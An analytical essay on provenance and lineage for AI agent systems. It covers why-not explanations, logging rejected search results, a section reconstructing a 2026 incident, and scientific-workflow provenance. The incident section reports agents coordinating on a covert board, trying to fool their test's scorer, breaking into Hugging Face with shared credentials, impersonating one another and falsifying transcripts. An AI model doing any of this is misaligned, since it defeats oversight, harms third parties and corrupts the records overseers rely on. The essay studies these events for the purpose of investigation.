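Later methods combine changes to data with changes to operations. For *d*, raising the limit to 12 and increasing its score enough to pass two more documents would have worked. For ranked lists, a method can also look for a small change in the weights. Raising the weight on match from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering the weight on recency to 0.3 would put *d* just ahead of the document that was tenth. But new weights also change the other documents' scores, so the tool would have to recompute the whole ranking to confirm that *d* made the top ten.

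### Reasoning backwards from an absent event

Databases keep their data and rules in one place, but in a network a missing event could have come from many machines. Wu and colleagues' method, negative provenance, starts from the missing event, works out every way it could have occurred, and finds what prevented each one.

In their example, a web server stops receiving requests from the internet. A request could have reached it only through the last of three switches, which could have received it only from the middle one. The middle switch would have forwarded a request if one had arrived, the switch had a rule for sending it on, and no higher-priority rule also matched. Requests did arrive and the switch had the right rule, but a higher-priority rule meant for another server's traffic was so general that it also matched web requests. Ordinary provenance can explain where that rule came from,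 because its installation is an event that did happen.

Ordinary provenance traces the chain of events that occurred, while negative provenance has to rule out every chain that could have produced the missing event. A single failed step rules out a chain, so if a rule requires three conditions and all three failed, any one of them explains why nothing happened. Wu and colleagues' program, Y! (pronounced "Why not?"), tries to report the failed condition with the shortest explanation. That works for diagnosis, but someone who wants to make the event happen needs to know all three.

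Applied to K, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The program gave Buyer only the purchasing rule and the risk note, so information from *d* could have reached Buyer only through the note.
2. Analyst could have taken that information only from its context, which the harness filled from memory and from Scout's results.
3. No earlier run had saved a note about *d*, which rules out memory.
4. The search tool returns a document if the index contains it, Scout's account may read it, and it ranks in the top ten. Only the last condition failed.
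5. The limit of 10 is a setting that someone entered, so the investigator can look up when it took effect and which version of the tool used it.

Y! could trace a fault to a setting like this, but not to the person who chose it unless the record included that person. It also couldn't determine that 10 was a bad choice, because it had no information about what a program was supposed to do.

The full graph of things that didn't happen is usually infinite, so Y! builds only the part needed to answer a given question. It keeps a log of when each item appeared and disappeared, with indexes for finding gaps in a given period. When the log grows too large, Y! deletes the oldest entries and marks any explanation that needs them as possibly incomplete. Without that mark, an investigator might mistake a deleted event for one that never happened. The same applies to K, since an expired log could make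 it look as if Analyst had never saved a note about *d*.

Wu and colleagues proved that their explanations contain only events and absences consistent with the run, are enough to account for the missing event, and include nothing unnecessary. The proof assumes that explicit rules describe the whole system. They also used Y! on several realistic faults in two kinds of network and reported a moderate overhead.

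### Comparing a failure with a success

A complete explanation can still be too long to use. *The Good, the Bad, and the Differences* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) proposes differential provenance, which compares the failure with a similar case that went well. In the paper's example, an operator writes a rule to send traffic from an untrusted group of addresses to a server with a security scanner. A typo makes the rule cover only half the addresses, so some requests go to the wrong server.

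The explanation for one misdirected request had 201 nodes, and the one for a correctly directed request had 156. Comparing them node by node gave 278 differences, more than the number of nodes in either explanation, because one wrong turn took the request past different switches and rules. The researchers' program, DiffProv, instead finds the first point where the two cases differ. In a copy of the system, it changes whatever is needed to make the failed case match the successful one, lets events continue from there, and repeats until the two agree. Here it needed to change only the faulty rule. DiffProv usually answered questions in under a minute.

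A comparable successful case is often available. Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 network problems from a mailing list, and 45 included one. In ten of those, the successful case belonged to another organisation, whose records the operator might not be able to see. DiffProv fails if the two cases start from different types of event, if the solution would change something the operator has declared fixed, or if it has to reverse a calculation that can't be reversed. It also treats the successful case as the goal, even when the operator would have wanted a different result for the failed one.

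Suppose the record for another supplier, L, ranked sixth and reached Analyst. Comparing K's review with L's would point to whatever lowered *d*'s score, such as its age, but not to the limit of 10, which applied to both reviews. Comparing it with an earlier, successful review of K that had a limit of 20 would instead point to the limit. The explanation therefore depends partly on which successful case the investigator chooses.

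### Recording what agents' software rejected

These methods depend on written rules and a limited set of possible events, and a language model has neither. Scout could have worded its query in countless ways, searched again or asked another agent, and no rule that an investigator can read determines which it would do. Exact why-not answers are therefore possible only for the parts of the system that run as ordinary code, and only if that code records what it rejected.

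| Step | What to record besides the result | Question it answers for K |
|---|---|---|
| Search cut-off | Rejected candidates and their scores, the limit, and the versions of the index and ranking code | Did the tool find *d* and drop it? |
| Filter | The rule's version, the items it removed and the condition each one failed | Did an age limit remove *d*? |
| Permission check | The account, the item and the rule that refused access | Could Scout's account read *d*? |
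| Timeout | The time limit, the time taken and whether a reply arrived later | Did a search finish too late? |
| Routing | The rule for choosing recipients, the values it tested and the agents it passed over | Why did Buyer get only the risk note? |

A search tool may leave out documents that Scout's account doesn't have permission to read, and Scout would then receive the same response as if they didn't exist. For timeouts, the record in the table shows that a reply was late but not what delayed it. *Zeno* (Wu, Chen and Phan, 2019) extends provenance to timing and reports that its debugger diagnosed several realistic performance faults.

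None of the nine relations in Wang and colleagues' scheme connects a step to an item that it rejected. In W3C PROV, a developer can record the cut-off as a separate activity:

```
activity(scoring)
activity(cutoff, [ex:limit=10])
wasGeneratedBy(ranking, scoring)
hadMember(ranking, d)
used(cutoff, ranking)
wasGeneratedBy(results, cutoff)
entity(results, [ex:size=10])
```

The ranking includes *d*, but the results don't. Without the size, a missing `hadMember` statement could mean that the software had failed to record a member. Because ten members are listed and the size is 10, the investigator knows that the list is complete.

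If another company runs the search tool, the manufacturer may not be able to add any of this. It could instead request 100 results and apply the limit of 10 in its own code, which can log the other 90. That may cost more per search, and the log would still omit any document ranked below 100th.

The extra storage depends mostly on how far down the ranking the log goes. Suppose each rejected candidate takes 50 bytes, enough for an identifier, a score and a short code for the reason. At 10,000 searches a day, logging 100 candidates per search takes 50 MB a day, or about 18 GB a year. Logging every document in a million-document index would take 500 GB a day.

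A log of the first 100 candidates and the tenth result's score covers most of what an investigator needs. For a document ranked lower, the investigator can calculate its score afterwards and compare it with the tenth result's. This requires the original versions of the document and the ranking code, and it assumes that the tool scored every document. Many tools save time by examining only part of the index. A document that scores above the tenth result but is missing from the log was probably in the part the tool skipped.

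A log of rejected items can reveal secrets. If an entry records that the software refused Scout access to a file called "K merger plans", anyone reading the log would learn that the file exists. The log therefore needs access rules at least as strict as those on the rejected documents, or should use identifiers that mean nothing to readers without access.

Wang and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to 2026, defines a trace as the artifacts that a run generated or consumed. This definition leaves out candidates that a tool rejected before an agent saw them, so a trace can meet it and still lack the evidence for a why-not answer. The survey can't settle whether someone has already adapted these methods to agents because, as Wang and colleagues caution, a work missing from their tables may still exist.

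### When the model left something out

Suppose the search had returned *d*, but Analyst had left it out of the risk note. The trace would show that Analyst had access to *d*, and no cut-off or filter would explain the omission. The investigator could then compare the run with successful ones and test whether any of the differences caused the omission.

DiffProv assumes that a system behaves much the same way each time, but two runs of one agent can differ at almost every step for no important reason. Comparing many runs helps show which differences matter. Suppose the notes mentioned the delivery record in 20 supplier reviews and omitted it in another 20. Analyst's instructions included a checklist that named delivery records in 17 of the reviews that mentioned the record, but in only 4 of those that omitted it. The checklist is a plausible explanation, but the manufacturer may have used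 it only for important suppliers, whose longer and clearer records could also explain the difference. To separate these explanations, the investigator can rerun Analyst's step on the same suppliers with and without the checklist.

In the actual case, *d* never arrived, so the investigator can supply it and rerun Analyst and Buyer, using groups of runs as in any other replay. The replay should present *d* as the search tool would have. Placing it at the top of the context with a label such as "important" would test the label as well as the record. Raising the limit to 14 would also add the documents ranked 11th to 13th, so the control group should receive those three documents without *d*.

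| Result of supplying *d* | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Buyer keeps K much more often | The missing record made a difference, so the search is worth fixing |
| Analyst's notes still leave out *d* | Finding the record wouldn't have been enough, and Analyst's instructions or model need attention |
| The notes mention *d*, but Buyer still rejects K | The obstacle is the purchasing rule or the way Buyer applies it |

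A replay with *d* supplied measures what the record would have changed, but it doesn't explain why Scout never ran a second search for delivery data. To investigate that, someone has to make a change, such as adding "check the supplier's delivery record" to Scout's instructions, and rerun Scout from the start. If Scout then looks for the record in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 before, the instruction would probably have prevented the omission. Another model or a clearer description of the search tool might also have prevented it, so the test doesn't show that the missing instruction was the only cause.

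## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face attack from agent records

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to work out what happened from the records the agents left behind. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack through more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than the handful of documents and three agents involved in Supplier K's rejection. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

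### The incident

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a known weakness in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found a place on a shared internal server where they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July.

Many of the agents had tasks that appear to have been impossible. OpenAI found in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test. Their reasoning shows that they expected this program to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI's version did not. Some looked for information about the program on Hugging Face, and on 11 July this search became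 an attack on the company's servers. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs stopped suddenly, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Matching the two companies' records

Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence, and for a week after the attack neither knew the other had the rest.

1. On 16 July, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents. It didn't yet know whose they were.
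2. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
3. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on their internal systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face.
4. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server and the same account at the outside service.

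According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. That was nine days after the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers and four days after the public disclosure.

The two records had no shared trace identifier, but the credentials happened to serve as one. Each credential is a long, unique string, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the companies could compare credentials without exchanging their logs.

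OpenAI had earlier evidence that could have shortened the search. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't recognise the board's significance at the time.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It recovered them from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used, then matched them with logs from its own platform. Those logs show what the agents did, but the agents' messages and written reasoning were in OpenAI's files.

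### From entries to messages

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the part of the server that held the board, which had about 20 million entries. The agents began their messages with the same two letters, so the investigators could narrow the copy to 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments, because agents sent files in hundreds or thousands of pieces. Programs reassembled the fragments by looking for numbered sequences, leaving about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the files but opened far fewer.

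They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning of one agent's run. They could search the transcripts for the action that created a given message and the agents that later read it. These searches supplied Generate and Use edges that no software had logged. The edges are inferred, but matching a message's exact text is much more reliable than matching texts by meaning.

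To cover the whole board, the investigators had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts in sections. From each section, the model picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and responded to. It summarised what they meant in context, because the messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense alone, and scored from 1 to 5 how much each had changed what its reader did. The scores are one model's opinion, since nobody reran a reader without the message. The resulting database had about 110,000 messages, more than the board itself, probably because it included many that agents had tried and failed to post.

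It was also hard to tell which agent had written a message, because agents chose their own names on the board. The investigators at first doubted that a name always referred to the same agent, and they took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project until fuller data showed that it was an agent's name. The agents had similar trouble. On 13 July one accidentally impersonated another, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. If the server had attached a run identifier to every entry, neither the agents nor the investigators would have had to rely on names.

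### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Agents often saw the current time, though, for example in a web server's reply. The investigators used these sightings as fixed points and assumed that the steps between them were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, for instance, they would date step 110 to 14:05.

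They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had another close by.

OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were fixed points, accurate to within seconds, and the estimates for the ten between fixed points were accurate to within a few minutes.

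OpenAI's report, which the investigators hadn't seen before they published theirs, allows one more comparison.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts Hugging Face credentials on the board | 10 July, about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Hugging Face's servers first disclose internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on those servers | 11 July, about 16:00 | 16:07 |

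The two accounts aren't fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Timing errors of a few minutes don't matter for following a plan over several days, but they can hide which of two agents acted first. If one agent read the other's message, the order is certain despite these errors.

### Testing for missing transcripts

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much these covered, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. A closer search by OpenAI found six.

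Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, because finding three of them is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 clearly concerned the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those. The transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, allowing for writers that the search had missed.

OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simpler rule. It included every ExploitGym transcript between 7 and 13 July that came from the two models involved and mentioned the board's location.

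| | First set | Final set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Signs of the break-in | Mentions of the board, plus the first set |
| Writing action found | 3 of 15 messages, then 6 after a closer search | 93 of 100 messages |
| Estimated share of activity | Roughly 30% | A bit over 90% |

Agents in the final set wrote six of the seven remaining messages, but the transcripts don't show them doing so. Some transcripts ended too early. For two of the messages, both from the same agent, a restart of the agent's computer had erased part of the record. That agent's reasoning mentioned messages under its name that it didn't remember sending. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it.

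The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts messages about the attack and the second counts all messages. With a sample of 100, the second could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The test starts from messages on the board, so it can't detect agents that took part without writing there.

After working with the first set, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They could follow chains of assignments from agent to agent only with the larger, final set. They also discovered that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts, which shows why logs need protection from the agents they describe. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs, but neither explains the difference.

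The manufacturer could run the same kind of test before it has to explain a decision. It could sample 100 notes from Analyst's memory and look for the trace of the run that wrote each one. If 30 of those traces were missing, about 30% of explanations that relied on a note from memory could not be traced back past that note.

### How the attack spread

An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help with its impossible task. The next morning it found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful and asked whether any other agent had access. On 10 July an agent called 38148c posted working credentials in response. Early the next day it reported the first successful intrusion. About 20% of the agents on the board were working on the attack at that point, and within hours more than 90% had taken part.

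The transcripts also show who gave out work. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While active, the newcomer sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and many recipients passed work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the newcomer. But the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face were others, including JAN183411 and LILY, so an investigator who blamed the board's most prominent organiser would have been wrong.

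Having records from both the writers and the readers of a message also helped to distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent created one because the main list had become too crowded. Wijk and colleagues think it had the idea independently, since it described the mailbox in its reasoning as a new convention. Later a third agent opened another agent's mailbox seven minutes after it was created, and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the same convention. Judging from the board alone, all the later mailboxes could have been copies of the first.

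### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
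| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, so many probably joined after reading about the attack on the board. Many also acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

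The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what changed its decision. OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records, though they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

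A replay could test this, for example by telling agents before they joined that Hugging Face had no information about the scorer. But the investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### What the records left open

Agents also communicated outside the main board. They used other parts of the same server, including a smaller board that started about five hours earlier, and exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server, but Wijk and colleagues didn't check this figure carefully. Their copy of the board dates from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough control of the server to change its contents. The investigators found no successful deletion but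 couldn't rule one out.

Other gaps remain because some transcripts are missing their ends. A large share of the agents on the board stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and all 11 main organisers of the attack had stopped by early that morning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't say whether the agents would have gone on to cheat the test successfully.

A transcript also begins with the agent's instructions, so it can't show where the agent's habits came from. The investigation's terms excluded how training produced the behaviour, which OpenAI studied separately by having models review records of past training. In one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common, and some earned a reward. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

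OpenAI concludes that training reinforced these habits, which is plausible, but a rising rate within one training run doesn't show that the rewards caused the attack. Testing that would require a comparable model trained without those rewards. Outside investigators also haven't checked the training records.

### AI agents as analysts

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, a person reading 200 words a minute would need about 80 years of full-time work to read them. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in API credits. Hugging Face says it also analysed the break-in largely with AI, and used an open-weight model to decode most of the attackers' encrypted commands.

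The analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the third had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

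Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They noticed no case of this but weren't confident they would have. Using another company's model for part of the work would have reduced this risk.

The analysts had to identify the transcript entries that supported each finding, so a person could open them. But the entries were hard to understand without the surrounding text, and the analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators ran 12 searches for particular kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts, but did not have time to read much of the output from some of them. Their classifier also confused messages about altering transcripts with messages about fooling the scorer, so they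 merged the two categories.

The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read this much material by hand in a month. The reconstructed times are easier to trust than the table of motives, because the investigators compared the times with 20 exact ones and had no such reference for the motives. Reading even 20 of the 100 transcripts closely by hand would have given a rough error rate for the labels.

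### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions, one of which it had asked to add. The investigators couldn't search its systems themselves and had to request data. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of records, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts because collecting more would take substantial time. It gathered the larger set after the second test showed how much was missing. The investigators got a nearly complete record because OpenAI was willing to provide it, though the terms didn't oblige it to.

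OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment apart from the API credits.

The investigators also acknowledge a pressure that no contract term could remove, since a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers have little way to judge how much it mattered, because they would need the transcripts and the copy of the board to repeat the completeness test or relabel the agents' motives, and OpenAI decides who can see them.

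## Getting recorded lineage used

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read the agents' records because of an emergency. Without one, recorded lineage may go unread. Scientists have long seen this happen, because the software that runs their computations has recorded lineage automatically since the 2000s.

### What scientific workflow systems recorded

A scientific workflow is a series of programs that pass data to one another. Researchers build and run workflows in systems such as Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails. *Re-thinking Workflow Provenance against Data-Oriented Investigation Lifecycle* (Alper, 2014), a report for Taverna's developers, describes an example from solar physics. The workflow searches one database for active regions on the Sun and a second for flares near each region, then adds the number of flares to the results.

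Taverna kept the workflow's description, which sets out the planned steps and the data that should pass between them. For each run, it recorded which steps ran, when they started and ended, and what they used and produced. VisTrails also saved every change a user made to a workflow, which let scientists return to an earlier version and compare results (Scheidegger, Koop and Santos, 2007).

According to Alper, scientists considered the description the most important part of the provenance. An AI agent has no equivalent description because it chooses its steps as it goes. Scout's instructions don't show which searches it ran, so its trace matters more than a Taverna run record did.

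### What the Provenance Challenges tested

In 2006, researchers who built provenance systems set themselves a common exercise, the first Provenance Challenge. Its workflow took 15 steps to combine four brain scans into an average brain and produce three pictures of it. Each team had to record the workflow's provenance and answer nine queries. Provenance Challenge lists all nine, and five of them show the range.

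| Query, in simplified form | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Find everything that led to one of the pictures | Links from each output back to its inputs |
| Find every alignment step that used a certain setting and ran on a Monday | Settings and dates |
| Find the pictures from runs where an input file contained a certain value | The contents of files |
| Compare two runs after a user replaced the last step | Records that software can match step by step |
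| Find the aligned versions of scans that a user had labelled "UChicago" | Notes that people added |

Teams could use fake programs that returned ready-made results, since the exercise was about provenance, not brain imaging. Seventeen teams took part, or 16 by the count in the published article. In the preprint of *The First Provenance Challenge*, Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues report that most teams could handle all nine queries. They couldn't yet tell whether the teams had obtained the same answers, partly because some queries were ambiguous.

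The exercise showed that experts could get answers from systems they had built. It didn't test whether scientists asked such questions or could answer them without help. Some builders had only recently started working on queries. Holland, Seltzer and colleagues (2007) say in *PASSing the provenance challenge* that they had concentrated on collecting and storing provenance before they took part.

While preparing the second challenge, the organisers came closer to asking about real use. In Provenance Challenge's *New Provenance Queries*, they invited teams to mark which queries mattered to their users. They also proposed a scenario in which someone returns to the brain workflow five years after a run, when the imaging software and its file formats have changed.

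### How often scientists used the records

Alper wrote that provenance had until recently been a "write once read never" product. The report found that scientists and their software used provenance heavily to design and run workflows, occasionally to analyse results, and almost never to publish them. When scientists did attach run records to an article, they often included them in raw form in case anyone needed to audit the work.

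Alper worked closely with Taverna and based this judgment on a review of research, without counting how often scientists opened a record or surveying them about it. The report's stronger evidence is that users turned intermediate results into final workflow outputs so that they could find them later, and wrote settings into file names. So they wanted to know where results came from, but they kept their own small records rather than search the automatic ones.

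Researchers sometimes cite the decay of old workflows as further evidence. In *Why Workflows Break*, Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues (2012) tried to rerun 92 Taverna workflows that scientists had shared. About 75% failed to run or to reproduce their results, as did 91% of those from 2007 to 2009. The causes were outside services that had changed or vanished, missing example data, missing software and poor descriptions.

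These failures show how quickly a stored procedure stops working, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone had consulted the lineage. Their result is a reason to keep run records. If an outside database has closed, nobody can rerun the workflow, but a record that includes the data can still show what the database returned. A saved run would also have supplied the missing example data.

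### Uses that need no reader

Software can use lineage without a person querying it. Suppose a scientist discovers that one of the four brain scans was faulty and replaces it. A system with lineage can work out which steps depended on that scan. It has to repeat the alignment and reshaping of that scan, the averaging, and the six steps that make the pictures. Those are nine of the 15 steps, and the results of the other six are still valid. If the scientist changes only the position of one slice, the system has to repeat two steps.

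Kepler's developers call this a "smart re-run". Kepler Project lists it among the expected uses of provenance, along with archiving results and inspecting intermediate ones to judge whether to trust an answer. Alper reports that several systems did reuse earlier results this way, and that scientists used run records to find which service had caused a failure. Repairing agents' memory after a source is withdrawn works on the same principle.

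Recorded histories have also helped researchers study how people work. *Examining Statistics of Workflow Evolution* used the VisTrails histories of people doing six course assignments, which ranged from an introductory exercise to an open-ended visualisation.

A record can also be worth keeping if people need it only rarely. If recording a run costs *c*, the chance that anyone will need the record is *q*, and having it then saves *s*, recording pays when

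*q* × *s* > *c*.

If a record costs two cents a run and there is one chance in 10,000 that someone will need it, it has to save more than $200 when it is needed to be worth the cost. An investigator could easily spend $200 worth of time reconstructing K's rejection. But *s* is zero if the investigator can't get the answer from the record, so a rarely used record is valuable only if it works when someone opens it.

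### Why scientists left the records alone

**Run records gave too much detail and too little about the scientific subject.** Alper and others examined 260 workflows from ten scientific fields. On average, up to 70% of a workflow's steps only prepared or organised data, for example by converting a file from one format to another. The run record gave these steps the same prominence as the analysis. On its page for the Provenance Challenge, Taverna's own team limited a query to one run "in order to avoid presenting too many results".

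The records also lacked details that scientists cared about. A scientist might want all the results for the galaxy M31 that used coordinates from a certain database. Taverna recorded that a step had taken one file and produced another, but not that the file concerned M31. According to Alper, all the teams in the challenge answered queries of this kind, but most first added information about the data's contents and wrote the queries by hand.

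Cohen-Boulakia, Eyal and colleagues, who include builders of Kepler and VisTrails, proposed "user views" that direct attention to meaningful provenance. Alper suggested letting scientists bookmark important steps. Both ideas suit agent traces, which are even longer than scientific workflow traces. But the cut-off that removed the delivery record *d* in K's case is the sort of routine step a user would hide, so a view should leave hidden steps in the record.

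Agent traces can be easier to search by subject, because prompts and documents are in ordinary language and an investigator can look for "K" or "fire". This works only if the operator saved the text, which OpenTelemetry doesn't do by default. The model call remains as opaque as the outside services in a Taverna workflow.

**Unfamiliar query languages.** The systems in the first challenge stored provenance in different kinds of database, and some had their own query language. In Taverna, a scientist also had to know what the workflow's designer had called each input and output. This plausibly put people off, but neither Alper nor Moreau and colleagues tested whether scientists with an easier tool would have asked more questions. Language models are most likely to remove this obstacle.

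**Gaps between tools.** Aktas and co-authors point out that scientists rarely create a dataset and derive everything from it in one workflow, so its history is fragmented. Moreau and colleagues add that a record built into one system becomes specific to that system, which causes difficulties when an application runs across several systems. Agents have the same problem whenever they call another company's tool or agent. Scientists still face it too. Suter and Coleman (2025) describe many workflow systems that have overlapping features and are hard to choose between.

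Recording a run took a scientist little effort, but making the record useful to others took more. Someone had to add the species, place or galaxy by hand when publishing the data, and most of the benefit went to later users. Alper also suggests that projects may not have asked for provenance features. The evidence here is indirect, because nobody compared projects where the person adding the information benefited from it with projects where someone else did.

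A company that runs agents has more reason to read its own traces, which help its developers fix faults, than to make them useful to outsiders. K would gain most from a clear explanation of its rejection, but K doesn't pay for the logging and can't see the log.

### Whether organisations read agent traces

There seems to be no survey of how many organisations read the traces they collect. The Medicare case shows that even a leading developer can leave an important trace unread for weeks.

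*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators miss when they look only at scores. Its main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those that more capable agents failed more often. Two language models read the logs of these tasks and judged whether the grader should have accepted the agent's result. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

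Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The researchers scored 13 models by the chance that an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row. Without the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that the flawed tasks averaged only about 1.6%, and the researchers had deliberately looked for low-scoring tasks. Removing any group of very hard tasks would raise the average, so the rise alone doesn't show that these tasks were flawed. The evidence that they were flawed comes from the manual checks, which found specific errors. Another team had independently found many of the same problems.

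The logs also showed a difference that an airline choosing between agents by score alone would have missed. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis isn't standard because it takes time and money, and because evaluators face too little accountability for skipping it. This is their opinion, not a survey result, but it fits the imbalance of costs and benefits in science. They expect the cost to be manageable because a model analyzing the finished log reads it only a few times, whereas the agent's own model rereads the log at every step.

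Better tools for reading traces appeared in 2025, including Docent, which the researchers used, and some public leaderboards now release logs alongside scores. Both make traces easier to read, but that doesn't mean anyone reads them.

### Asking questions in plain language

Flowcept, the system that implements PROV-AGENT, comes with an agent that answers plain-language questions about its provenance database while a workflow is running. Scientists can use it without learning a query language or the database's field names. Souza and colleagues show it answering one of their example queries about the metal printer, but they don't report how often its answers are right.

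A user who asks a question in ordinary language can leave open a choice that a query language would require them to make. Suppose the manufacturer asks, "Which reports influenced K's rejection?" If the tool looked up everything that Analyst and Buyer used, a reader could easily mistake access for influence. The tool should therefore show the query it ran, the records it found, and whether each link was logged, inferred or declared.

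It should also warn the user when a log is incomplete, since Scout's ten results can't show whether the search tool found a delivery record for K.

### Testing a lineage system

A company can test whether its lineage is usable before needing it, for example by seeing whether a newcomer can use it to answer a given question within an hour.

1. Choose a past decision that someone has already explained, so that there is a correct answer to compare with. Use a run from several months ago, because old versions and deleted files are part of the difficulty.
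2. Write the questions in advance. For K, they could be "Which reports did Buyer count?" and "Do they have a common source?" Add one that the record can't answer, such as whether Buyer would have kept K without the memory note.
3. Give them to someone who didn't build the agents or the logging, and don't help. Ask for the answer and the entries that support it.
4. Sort the failures. If the entry doesn't exist, the company needs more logging. If the newcomer couldn't find it, the search tool needs work. If the newcomer found it and misread it, the labels are probably unclear.

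Even if five out of five newcomers succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level.

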